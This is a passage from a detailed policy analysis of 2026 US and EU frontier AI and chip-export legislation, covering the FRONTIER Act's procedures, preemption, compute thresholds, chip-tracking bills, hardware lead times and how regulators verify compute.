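The administration feared that the models could help people carry out cyberattacks, and a particular vulnerability prompted it to act. Officials had a reasonable case for using their existing powers. Export controls work quickly, and Congress had not passed a law designed for this situation. If the danger was as serious as officials believed, waiting for such a law would have left the models available to attackers.

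Bullock criticizes the process behind the decision but takes no position on whether the decision was wise, since people disagreed about how serious the vulnerability was. The department improvised with powers that Congress had not written for frontier AI, its use of them was legally questionable, and Anthropic had no due process. ARI describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. Developers could not look up the standard their models had to meet.

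The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with a set procedure:

- The Commerce Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency the order can come first.
- The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
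- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs fresh findings to renew it.
- The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal.

An order could also be narrower than the June withdrawal, for example by suspending access only for certain customers or only until the developer adds a safeguard.

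The bill's weak point is the provisional stage. A provisional order could last more than twice as long as the 19 days that Anthropic's models were unavailable, and during that time a court could hear only constitutional claims. A drafter could let a judge review the evidence within a week or so while leaving the order in force.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration might avoid the rule by giving another reason, such as keeping ordinary commercial technology from a rival country. The rule also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so neither the emergency power nor its procedural protections would apply to models trained with less. Kaplan's December disclosure for Anthropic put most of the Claude models released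 in 2026 below that level.

### Slow passage and the bargain over state law

Congress has been slow to act on any of this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. The sponsors split it up, and eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

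LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but with 56 Senate seats they would still need the president's signature and at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

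State law has been the hardest part of the negotiations. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June draft proposed narrower limits on state laws. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, rejected any attempt to restrict what states can do. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI also said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue.

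Bullock worried that courts would judge a state law by what it does in practice, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California restriction on selling certain pork because it in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which federal law regulated. By the same reasoning, courts could strike down a state law on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by retraining their models. They would almost certainly have struck down a Texas law against developing systems to make illegal deepfakes.

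The FRONTIER Act displaces state rules only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting, and it expressly leaves room for laws that protect children. But its preemption clause has no expiry date and is unclear in two places. It bars states from imposing "new" obligations, which might spare existing state laws, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names those laws as the clause's targets. The clause also protects developers of any AI model, while the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so a court would have to decide whether a state could still require safety reports for models below the federal compute threshold.

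The sponsors' main argument for preemption is that developers need one national standard (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). For now the differences between states are manageable. A developer that reports ordinary incidents within 72 hours meets the deadline in all three. The argument would be stronger if states began to demand conflicting tests or safeguards.

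Trahan's new version would displace only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. If the federal deadline stayed at 72 hours, it would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 48 hours. Developers would lose the single standard that made the bargain attractive to many of them.

### Definitions that may age badly

A separate law is harder to correct than a purchasing clause. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check that. But it can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

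The definition of catastrophic risk could become outdated too. Both laws require the harm to come from a single incident. If criminals used a model in 100 unrelated attacks that each caused $20 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would meet the $1 billion threshold. The June draft left out the single-incident requirement, and the sponsors put it back in July.

Supporters of licensed verifiers see them as a way to keep technical details out of the statute. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for having verifiers judge each company's safety plan instead of fixing detailed standards in law. Verifiers can then update testing methods without a change to the statute, but this does not help with the compute threshold, because a developer below it never has to hire a verifier.

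### Amodei's outline and fears of regulatory capture

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more demanding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his law would make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

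The FRONTIER Act already covers some of this, but it has no waiting period and would let the government stop training only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. A waiting period would also need a new trigger, because the law would have to define "much stronger". If a developer met that trigger three times in a year, the waits would total 180 to 270 days, although the developer could continue other research during them.

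David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that they can shape and their competitors will struggle to meet. The worry has some basis. The California Legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a legal duty to publish one added little work for them, while a newcomer would have to write one from scratch.

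The tiers in the FRONTIER Act weaken the objection, because the most expensive duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. A more realistic danger is that developers will capture the verifiers. The bill bars compliance auditors from having a financial stake in the developer and bars developers from tying auditors' pay to the result. It also requires conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers. But the developer still chooses its own verifier. If only five companies needed one, a verifier that lost a client would lose a fifth of its potential market. The regulator could reduce the pressure to please clients by assigning a verifier to each company and paying the verifiers from a common fee.

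Amodei's waiting period could protect the leading company or hold it back, depending on which developers the law requires to wait. If every developer must wait when it reaches a given capability level, the leader keeps its head start. If only the first must wait, its competitors have two or three months to catch up, and they can reach the same level without any delay for safety checks.

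## Deciding when to legislate and when duties begin

The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July, but three bills on chip exports could become law before the end of 2026 because their sponsors found a larger bill to include them in. A law can pass early without its duties starting early. A drafter can choose separately when the law passes, when companies must comply and when the threshold is next revised, so urgency about one date is not always a reason to hurry the others.

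### The chip rule that Congress dropped in 2025

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year to set military policy and authorise spending. Legislators like to attach provisions on other subjects, called riders, because the bill almost always passes.

On 4 September 2025 Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, proposed adding a rule on AI chips to the defence bill. Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025) reported that manufacturers would have had to offer advanced chips to American firms before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". The Senate passed the bill with this rule, known as the GAIN AI Act, by 77 votes to 20, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. According to Bloomberg reporter Eastland, Nvidia then led a lobbying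 campaign against the rule with the White House's support, and negotiators left it out of the final bill.

Weeks later, the administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though Lau and colleagues note that none had shipped by then. The GAIN AI Act would have given American customers first claim on the chips without banning these sales.

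Another technology rider survived in the same defence act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. It put the Treasury's rules on investment in foreign technology companies into statute and extended them to supercomputing and hypersonic systems. Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026) explains that the act gives the government 450 days to implement the changes, which runs to 13 March 2027. The Treasury already had a working version of these rules, so the rider contained fewer new requirements for companies to oppose. Congress also attached the rules to a bill that was certain to pass, but did not demand immediate compliance.

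### Three chip bills in the 2026 package

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, by 42–0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). By July it had also advanced the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. According to a report reproduced in *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, all three bills were in the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes agreed by the senators in charge of the defence bill.

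The Senate did not debate that package in the summer. A motion to begin debate failed 50–46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes it needed, because Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

In November, the bills gained new support because of a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials had investigated for suspected chip smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed. As of 5 December, congressional leaders had not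 published the final text, which Eastland's sources described as having "minimal changes".

| Bill | Main requirement | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | No sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; limits on Chinese firms' remote access | Ban cut from two years to 18 months in the July version; remote-access terms added |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad | Several changes to its timing and wording |
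| MATCH Act | Negotiations with allies on chipmaking equipment, followed by American controls that apply abroad | Companies may service restricted tools with US permission; an earlier version banned this |

The length of the AI Overwatch Act's proposed ban on chip sales to China is uncertain. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, while Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on chips of Blackwell calibre. Both could be right if the permanent ban covers only faster chips. If the president signed the bill on 18 December 2026, an 18-month ban would last until 18 June 2028.

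### The case for attaching the bills

A president who dislikes a rider has to veto the whole defence bill to stop it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants more defence spending and continued funding for the Iran war, so he would have to sign the bill almost regardless of what it contained. The White House had helped with the drafting, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the White House had endorsed none of the three measures.

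Supporters also argue that each month of delay lets more chips reach China. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips there, and Asianet Newsable describes an earlier indictment over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* repeats the House China committee's view that one smuggling case was a "wake-up call". According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Nvidia's chief executive accepted in testimony on 1 December that some chips had ended up in China, although the company maintains that it obeyed the law. This evidence supports tracking chips after export but has less bearing on the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking machines.

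A statute would also bind later presidents. The H200 decision showed how quickly an administration can relax a control that exists only in regulations. The Business Times adds that Republican leaders have a reason to settle their own terms now, because Democrats take over both chambers in January. Waiting might do only modest harm, however, because Jeffries, who is due to become speaker on 3 January, supports the provisions, so the sponsors could probably try again. But the next annual defence bill might not pass until December 2027.

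The defence bill, usually certain to pass, is less certain this time because it now needs to be attached to another bill. Federal funding expires after 11 December, and Richman's (2026) *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, has begun the process for a combined bill that would keep the government open and might include the defence act. The chip rules therefore depend on the defence bill, which may depend on a spending deal, which depends on a compromise over Iran. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits* found negotiators optimistic but still undecided on whether to include the defence bill. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* was more pessimistic. The head of one group that supports the chip bills put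 the chance of at least a couple of them passing at up to 65 per cent.

### The case for a defence bill without riders

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues in Townhall for a "clean" bill that deals only with the military. One reason to agree is that most members would have only a few days to read a package that authorises more than a trillion dollars in defence spending, since Thune wanted the text out over the weekend of 5 December and votes the following week.

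That objection is weaker for the Chip Security Act, which a committee examined and approved unanimously, than for the remote-access terms in the AI Overwatch Act, which the White House contributed to only in November. Those terms could also settle the dispute over whether Commerce has the power to control rented computing, so a careless definition could affect much of the cloud industry.

Tiahrt's main argument rests on the history of satellite export controls. In 1998 Congress learned that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, and used that year's defence act to classify commercial satellites as munitions. Tiahrt voted for the act. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American export rules. The Defense and State Departments eventually concluded that the controls were harming American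 industry and security, but they could not relax a classification that Congress had written into law. Reform took nearly 15 years, until another defence act, signed in January 2013, returned the decision to the president.

Among the 2026 measures, the comparison fits the Chip Security Act better than a ban on selling Blackwells to China. The satellite rules burdened sales to friendly countries, and the Act could do the same, since it covers advanced AI chips sent anywhere abroad. A ban on sales to China would not affect sales to Germany, but it would give Huawei a larger protected market in which to improve its own chips. Tiahrt reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those sales grew while American export controls were already in place, so the figure alone cannot show how much difference another ban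 would make.

The satellite case is also a stronger argument against a rule that nobody can revise than against putting a rule in a defence bill. If the 1998 act had let the president reclassify satellites after a review, the mistake might have lasted only three or four years.

### Whether the technology is ready

Trade associations object to requiring technology that nobody has tested at scale. SIA (2026), which represents American chipmakers, called the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have the government's standards institute, NIST, evaluate the options with industry before imposing any requirement. Security features can also create new weaknesses. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper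 chip, an encryption device with built-in access for officials, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that prototypes for location checks already run on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia has itself called software-based checks technically feasible. It also points out that the associations' demand is circular, because they want the technology validated globally before any mandate, but manufacturers have little reason to deploy it globally until one exists.

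On 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. Nvidia's ability to make this a condition of sale weakens the industry's argument that location tracking is infeasible. But the announcement does not show that the software would still work if an owner tried to falsify a processor's location, and such owners are the main concern. The evidence supports passing a law now with a simple reporting duty, and delaying harder technical requirements until someone has tested whether they can be circumvented.

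### The slower European calendar

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026, and agreement on the text is unlikely before late 2027. Its duties would then start gradually. If the law entered into force in early 2028, member states would have until early 2029 to decide which public services need which level of protection from foreign control. Public bodies that had to change provider would then have up to 12 months to do it, so the last ones might move in 2030, almost four years after the proposal.

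American legislators can add a chip rule to a defence bill in a few weeks, if the right committee leaders agree. The European process gives companies much more warning and critics more chances to find mistakes, such as the draft's reference to the wrong article. It also gives legislators time to respond to new technology. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 contained no compute threshold. Negotiators added the 10^25 figure only in late 2023, after ChatGPT had changed what they were regulating.

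Four years is too long to wait for a rule about today's smuggling. But a long legislative process is less of a problem than it appears for requirements that manufacturers must build into new chips, provided companies can foresee those requirements and start work before the final vote.

### Why hardware duties need lead time

A developer can prepare a safety report within a few months, but a chip manufacturer that needs new circuits has to design them, make test chips, find the faults and start volume production, which typically takes several years for an advanced processor. Designers settle the main features long before the first sale. A duty to add a sensor or a protected counter therefore affects a future generation of chips, whatever date the law sets.

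Firmware is faster to change. A manufacturer may be able to add a location report to existing chips with an update, because the chips already communicate over a network and hold secret keys. The right lead time depends on which of these the duty requires:

- **Reports from sellers and owners** need a form, an official to receive it and perhaps three months' notice.
- **Firmware features** need testing on each model of chip and a way to correct faults, which might take six months to a year.
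- **New circuits** need a full design cycle, unless the manufacturer has already planned them.

A requirement for new chips does not cover those already in use. Suppose the computing power that manufacturers sell doubles every year, and from next January every new chip must have a certain feature. Half of all the computing power ever sold would have it after one year, and three-quarters after two. If sales were flat and the old stock equalled five years of sales, only two-sevenths, or 29 per cent, would have the feature after two years. Even if sales doubled every year, the quarter still without the feature after two years would be plenty for a developer who wants to avoid it.

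The U.S. Senate version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced that May, dealt with only some of this stock. It required a covered chip to have a feature for checking its location before it was exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip already in a Norwegian data centre could stay there without the feature, but would need it before being resold to a company in Sweden in 2028. Older chips that couldn't be updated to add the feature might have been hard to resell.

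The lack of a technical standard can delay a hardware duty as much as the lack of the necessary circuits. If the law requires "reliable" verification but nobody has defined how often a chip must report, how precise the location must be or how many false alarms are acceptable, two manufacturers can sell very different products and both claim to comply. A drafter can set a deadline for the standard and start the hardware duty a fixed time after its publication. The law also needs a fallback, such as an interim standard that applies after 18 months, because officials could otherwise postpone the duty indefinitely by never finishing the standard.

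### How the Chip Security Act changed

Cotton's bill phased in its requirements so that the first could take effect before the technology was perfect. Within 180 days of enactment, Commerce would have to require location verification "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. Licence holders would also have to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

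Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would study whether to add further mechanisms, including ways to resist tampering, verify what a chip was computing and change how illegally acquired chips work. The study would have to estimate each mechanism's effect on performance, its risk of introducing new vulnerabilities and the cost of defeating it at scale. If Commerce found any of the mechanisms appropriate, it would have up to two more years to require them.

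Assuming the president had signed that version on 18 December 2026, the latest dates would have been:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Location verification with existing techniques | 16 June 2027 |
| Study of additional mechanisms | 18 December 2027 |
| Any additional mechanisms compulsory | 18 December 2029 |
| Annual reviews of new mechanisms | December 2028 to December 2031 |

The order makes sense, but the last hardware deadline is tight. If the study recommended a new circuit in December 2027 and manufacturers needed three years to design and produce it, the first chips would arrive a year late. Two years is reasonable for firmware or for a feature a manufacturer has already planned.

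Later texts softened the first phase. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July, extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which might let a manufacturer put the mechanism in the server or its casing. An amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) in August would have required only a mechanism that "permits" location verification. On a literal reading, a chip could comply as long as someone could check its location, even if no one did.

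By June 2026 the study had moved to the front of the proposal. In the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would first require Commerce to assess possible mechanisms, starting on the day of enactment and in consultation with the public. Eastland's account of the December package mentions "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that a company might comply by keeping verified records of its stock. If so, the rule would be much easier to meet quickly, but a smuggler who can falsify a shipping document may also be able to falsify an inventory.

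A drafter can estimate how many more chips would leave without the mechanism if the deadline moved from 180 days to a year. If manufacturers exported 100,000 covered chips a month, the number would be about 600,000. Buyers who wanted untracked chips would also have time to order early. A compromise would be to keep the 180-day deadline for large shipments to countries with a record of diversion and allow a year for all other shipments.

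Cotton's bill also contained a way to encourage early adoption. It required Commerce to recommend in its annual reports where export rules could be more flexible for chips with the new mechanisms. If a compliant chip received its licence in two weeks and an ordinary one in four months, many buyers would ask for the feature before it became compulsory.

### A duty that waits for a capability

Under some proposals, legislators would pass a law now, but its strictest duties would begin only when AI reaches a stated level of ability. This can appeal both to legislators who doubt the danger, because the law imposes little burden unless the danger appears, and to those who fear it, because the law is in place before an emergency.

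Suppose Congress passed a law that, once an AI system could carry out a complete research project in AI without human help, would require every large AI cluster to verify what its chips were computing. Somebody would have to decide when a system had reached that point, and each candidate has a weakness. The developer would know first, but reporting it would trigger a costly duty for the developer itself. A testing office such as CAISI has the expertise, but it sees unreleased models only if developers share them. The Commerce Secretary has the authority to act, but serves in an administration that has a financial reason to wait if it earns a quarter of the revenue from certain chip sales.

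The best arrangement would probably divide the work among developers, CAISI and the Secretary. The law could require developers to report specified test results and internal uses, including for models they do not plan to release. CAISI would publish a finding, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to start the duty or explain in writing why not. Companies could challenge the finding in court while preparing to comply.

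The statute also needs to define the evidence that triggers the duty. It might describe several tasks and start the duty when independent evaluators find that a system can complete most of them reliably at a stated cost. A single benchmark is too easy to max out or game, and people could argue for years about a phrase such as "human-level research". The cost matters because one success in ten attempts means something quite different at $50 per attempt than at $5 million. The law should also specify whether a model counts if it passes only with its safeguards removed, because anyone who stole the weights could remove them.

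Even a prompt decision would come too late for new hardware. If a model reaches the capability in March 2028, evaluators take three months to confirm it and the Secretary takes another month to decide, the duty would begin in July 2028. If manufacturers start designing the required circuit then and need three years, the first compliant chips would arrive in July 2031, and older chips would still be running long after that.

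A law can shorten the gap by requiring manufacturers to build the feature by a fixed date and leaving only its use dormant. If design began in December 2026, chips with the circuit might be available in late 2029. In this example, that is still more than a year after the capability appears, so the law would also need measures that can start within weeks, such as inspections of large sites and records from cloud providers.

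Buyers would meanwhile own chips with a monitoring feature that nobody used. The feature would add some cost, and an attacker might exploit it, which is the worry behind the Clipper comparison. Foreign customers might choose chips without it, as satellite buyers once chose products without American parts. A dormant hardware duty is therefore easiest to defend when the feature is immediately useful to the owner, as attestation would be to a bank protecting its data.

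A duty that starts by default is harder to evade than one that starts only after an official makes a finding. The MATCH Act works roughly this way. American officials negotiate with allies for a period, and then the government must impose controls. An AI law could similarly start a duty on 1 January 2030 unless the Secretary found, with published evidence, that no system had come close to the stated capability, so officials would have to justify any delay.

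Congress can postpone any date it has set. For example, negotiators may use the December spending package to delay a ban on many hemp products, which is due to take effect after 11 December. The longer the wait before a duty begins, the more time its opponents have to find a similar bill to which they can attach a delay.

### Revising the threshold

A compute threshold needs its own schedule for updates because the capability that a fixed number represents changes over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold left unchanged for three years ends up 216 times too high. Legislators have tried several ways to prevent this.

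| Method | Example | Who can change the number | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Satellite classification of 1998 | The legislature | A mistake can last for many years |
| Agency update | FRONTIER Act | The regulator, upwards only | The number cannot follow improving efficiency |
| Delegated act | EU AI Act | The European Commission, subject to a veto | The Commission can leave the number alone |
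| Scheduled review | California's SB 53 | The legislature, after annual advice | Legislators can ignore the advice |
| Expiry date | Great American AI Act draft | The legislature, by renewing the duties | The duties can lapse during a political dispute |

A fixed number is clear, so developers can plan around it, and a hostile administration cannot quietly raise it. It suits a short-lived duty, such as an 18-month sales ban, because Congress will soon have to revisit the subject anyway.

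Agency updates are faster. The American remote-access rule, for example, took effect while Commerce was still collecting comments. This speed helps only if the agency wants to act and the law lets it move the threshold in the direction needed. The regulator needs the power to raise the threshold, to protect small companies from rules that have become too broad, and the power to lower it, to keep capable new models in scope.

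Some statutes give an agency this power by cross-reference, perhaps without legislators noticing. Cotton's bill covered chips in certain export-control classes and any successor classes, with no performance figure of its own, so Commerce could change the law's reach by redefining those classes. If Commerce raised the main TPP limit from 4,800 to 20,000 and adjusted the other tests to match, the H100, at about 16,000, would no longer need location checks. Such flexibility would have spared satellite manufacturers a long wait, but it also weakens the argument that a statute stops presidents from trading controls away. A drafter can limit it, for instance by stating that any chip covered at enactment must stay covered for three years unless Congress votes to remove it.

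The EU's delegated acts put a check on the executive without requiring a new law. After the European Commission adopts a change to the AI Act's threshold, the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. A change could take effect within about half a year of adoption. In practice, the obstacle has been getting the Commission to start the process.

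Scheduled reviews are meant to overcome that inertia, but a review that ends in advice may change nothing. If California's first review recommends a lower threshold and the legislature takes a year to agree, efficiency gains could by then have made the new threshold six times too high. Expiry dates force a decision, but they give the most power to whoever benefits from inaction. A developer that dislikes an expiring safety duty or sales ban need only delay its renewal or wait for it to lapse.

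Combining the methods would work better than relying on any one of them. A statute could set the threshold at 10^26 operations and halve it every January unless the regulator published reasons for a different figure between 10^24 and 10^27. If the regulator did nothing, the threshold would fall anyway, reaching 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. The regulator would still have to watch the evidence, because annual halving is slower than the estimated gains in efficiency.

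Companies also need notice when a threshold falls. A developer might begin a 90-day training run planned at 4 × 10^25 operations when the limit is 5 × 10^25, and the limit could drop to 2.5 × 10^25 halfway through. The simplest solution is to keep the old threshold for runs already under way if the developer has told the regulator about them. This exemption should expire after a set period so that developers can't use it for years by prolonging a run. For hardware, looser limits can take effect at once, but stricter ones should allow time for firmware changes or a new design, depending on what they require.

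## Checking compliance and penalising breaches

Regulators have so far relied on companies' own figures to find out who has crossed a threshold. They can check a figure they doubt against the developer's purchases, electricity use, cloud bills and chip locations, and against what inspectors find on site.

### How a developer estimates training compute

The most detailed official method is in the guidelines on general-purpose models that the European Commission (2025) issued under the AI Act. A developer can multiply four numbers:

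C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

The guidelines also allow an estimate based on the model's design. For a dense language model, in which every parameter (a learned number) helps to process every token, the number of training operations is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^24 operations. The two methods draw on different records, so an inspector can ask for both estimates and check one against the other.

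Utilisation is the easiest of the four numbers to get wrong. Invoices record the chips and hours, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed, but only the developer's logs record how busy the chips were. In *Thomson* (2026), a developer applied the Commission's formula to its own models and estimated the larger one's training compute at about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. It used utilisation rates measured while training the smaller model, which were as high as 85 per cent in one long stage. Assuming 30 per cent throughout would have given less than half that total. The difference had no legal effect, because even at 100 per cent utilisation the model would have stayed far below 10^25.

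### When a declared figure could fall on either side

The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, provided the developer documents its assumptions. Suppose a developer ran 8,000 H100s for 30 days. At full speed they would have performed about 2.05 × 10^25 operations, and the declared figure depends on utilisation:

| Utilisation | Declared figure | Range within the 30 per cent margin |
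|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.2 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 to 8.0 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 8.2 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 to 1.07 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 1.03 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 to 1.33 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 1.23 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 |

At 40 per cent, the developer would declare a model below the EU threshold of 10^25, although the true total could be above it. For any declared figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. A drafter could require a notification whenever the top of the developer's range exceeds the threshold. This would cover some models that are below it, which is acceptable if the duty is only to notify.

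Whether a model crosses the threshold can also depend on which operations count. Developers must include those used to generate private training data, even data they later discard. If the developer in the 40 per cent case had used another 2 × 10^24 operations to generate such data, its total would be 1.02 × 10^25. It could leave those operations out if it had used them for failed experiments, safety tests or training a larger "teacher" model for distillation. An inspector therefore needs to know what each job was for as well as how many chips it used.

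A developer may use the same chips to train a model one week and to answer users' questions the next. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of rules for models in use, points out that even the most detailed proposal for measuring compute under the AI Act covers only training. An auditor therefore has to separate the two uses in the developer's records.

### What outside records can prove

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
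|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate | How the developer reached its figure | That the developer disclosed every run |
| Purchase records | How many chips a company bought | Where the chips are now, or what they computed |
| Power records | That a site ran a heavy load on certain dates | That the load was AI training |
| Cloud billing | The chips and hours one customer used with one provider | The purpose of the work, or use elsewhere |
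| Customer identity | Who signed the contract and who owns that company on paper | Whom the customer is really working for |
| Location check | That a chip was within a certain distance of a server | Who was using it |
| On-site inspection | Which chips and logs were there that day | What happens after the inspectors leave |

Purchase records cover most of the world's frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip does not establish which building it is in, and Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

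The 8,000 H100s in the example would draw about 10 megawatts. A utility's records would show whether a site had used that much power for the whole 30 days, but not whether the chips had trained a language model or simulated the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test would wrongly identify other work as AI training. Some cryptocurrency mines draw as much power as a large data centre, with a similarly steady load.

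Cloud providers can monitor computing jobs more closely. Software that uses signals such as power, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, according to Ansari. But if training runs are rare, most alerts could be false. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software judged 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 50 other jobs, so about five in six alerts would be false. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. It could help officials choose which customers to question, but it is too unreliable to justify a penalty.

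Identity checks, such as those in the American remote-access rule of November 2026, link computing power to a legal person. Shell companies weaken these checks. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the think tank CNAS, points out that someone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can take years to expose it.

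A customer who splits work between providers also hides the total from each of them. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold. A regulator could collect these counts and add them up, provided the customer used the same identity with every provider.

### Finding undeclared data centres

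If a developer hides a whole site, there is no declaration to check. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A data centre a tenth of that size uses the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container. In the satellite study they rely on, software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

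A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would be just too small for satellites to spot, but it could still train a powerful model. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in just under ten months. The American remote-access threshold is about 760 H100s, a thirteenth of that size, so enforcing it depends on sales records, customer checks and informants.

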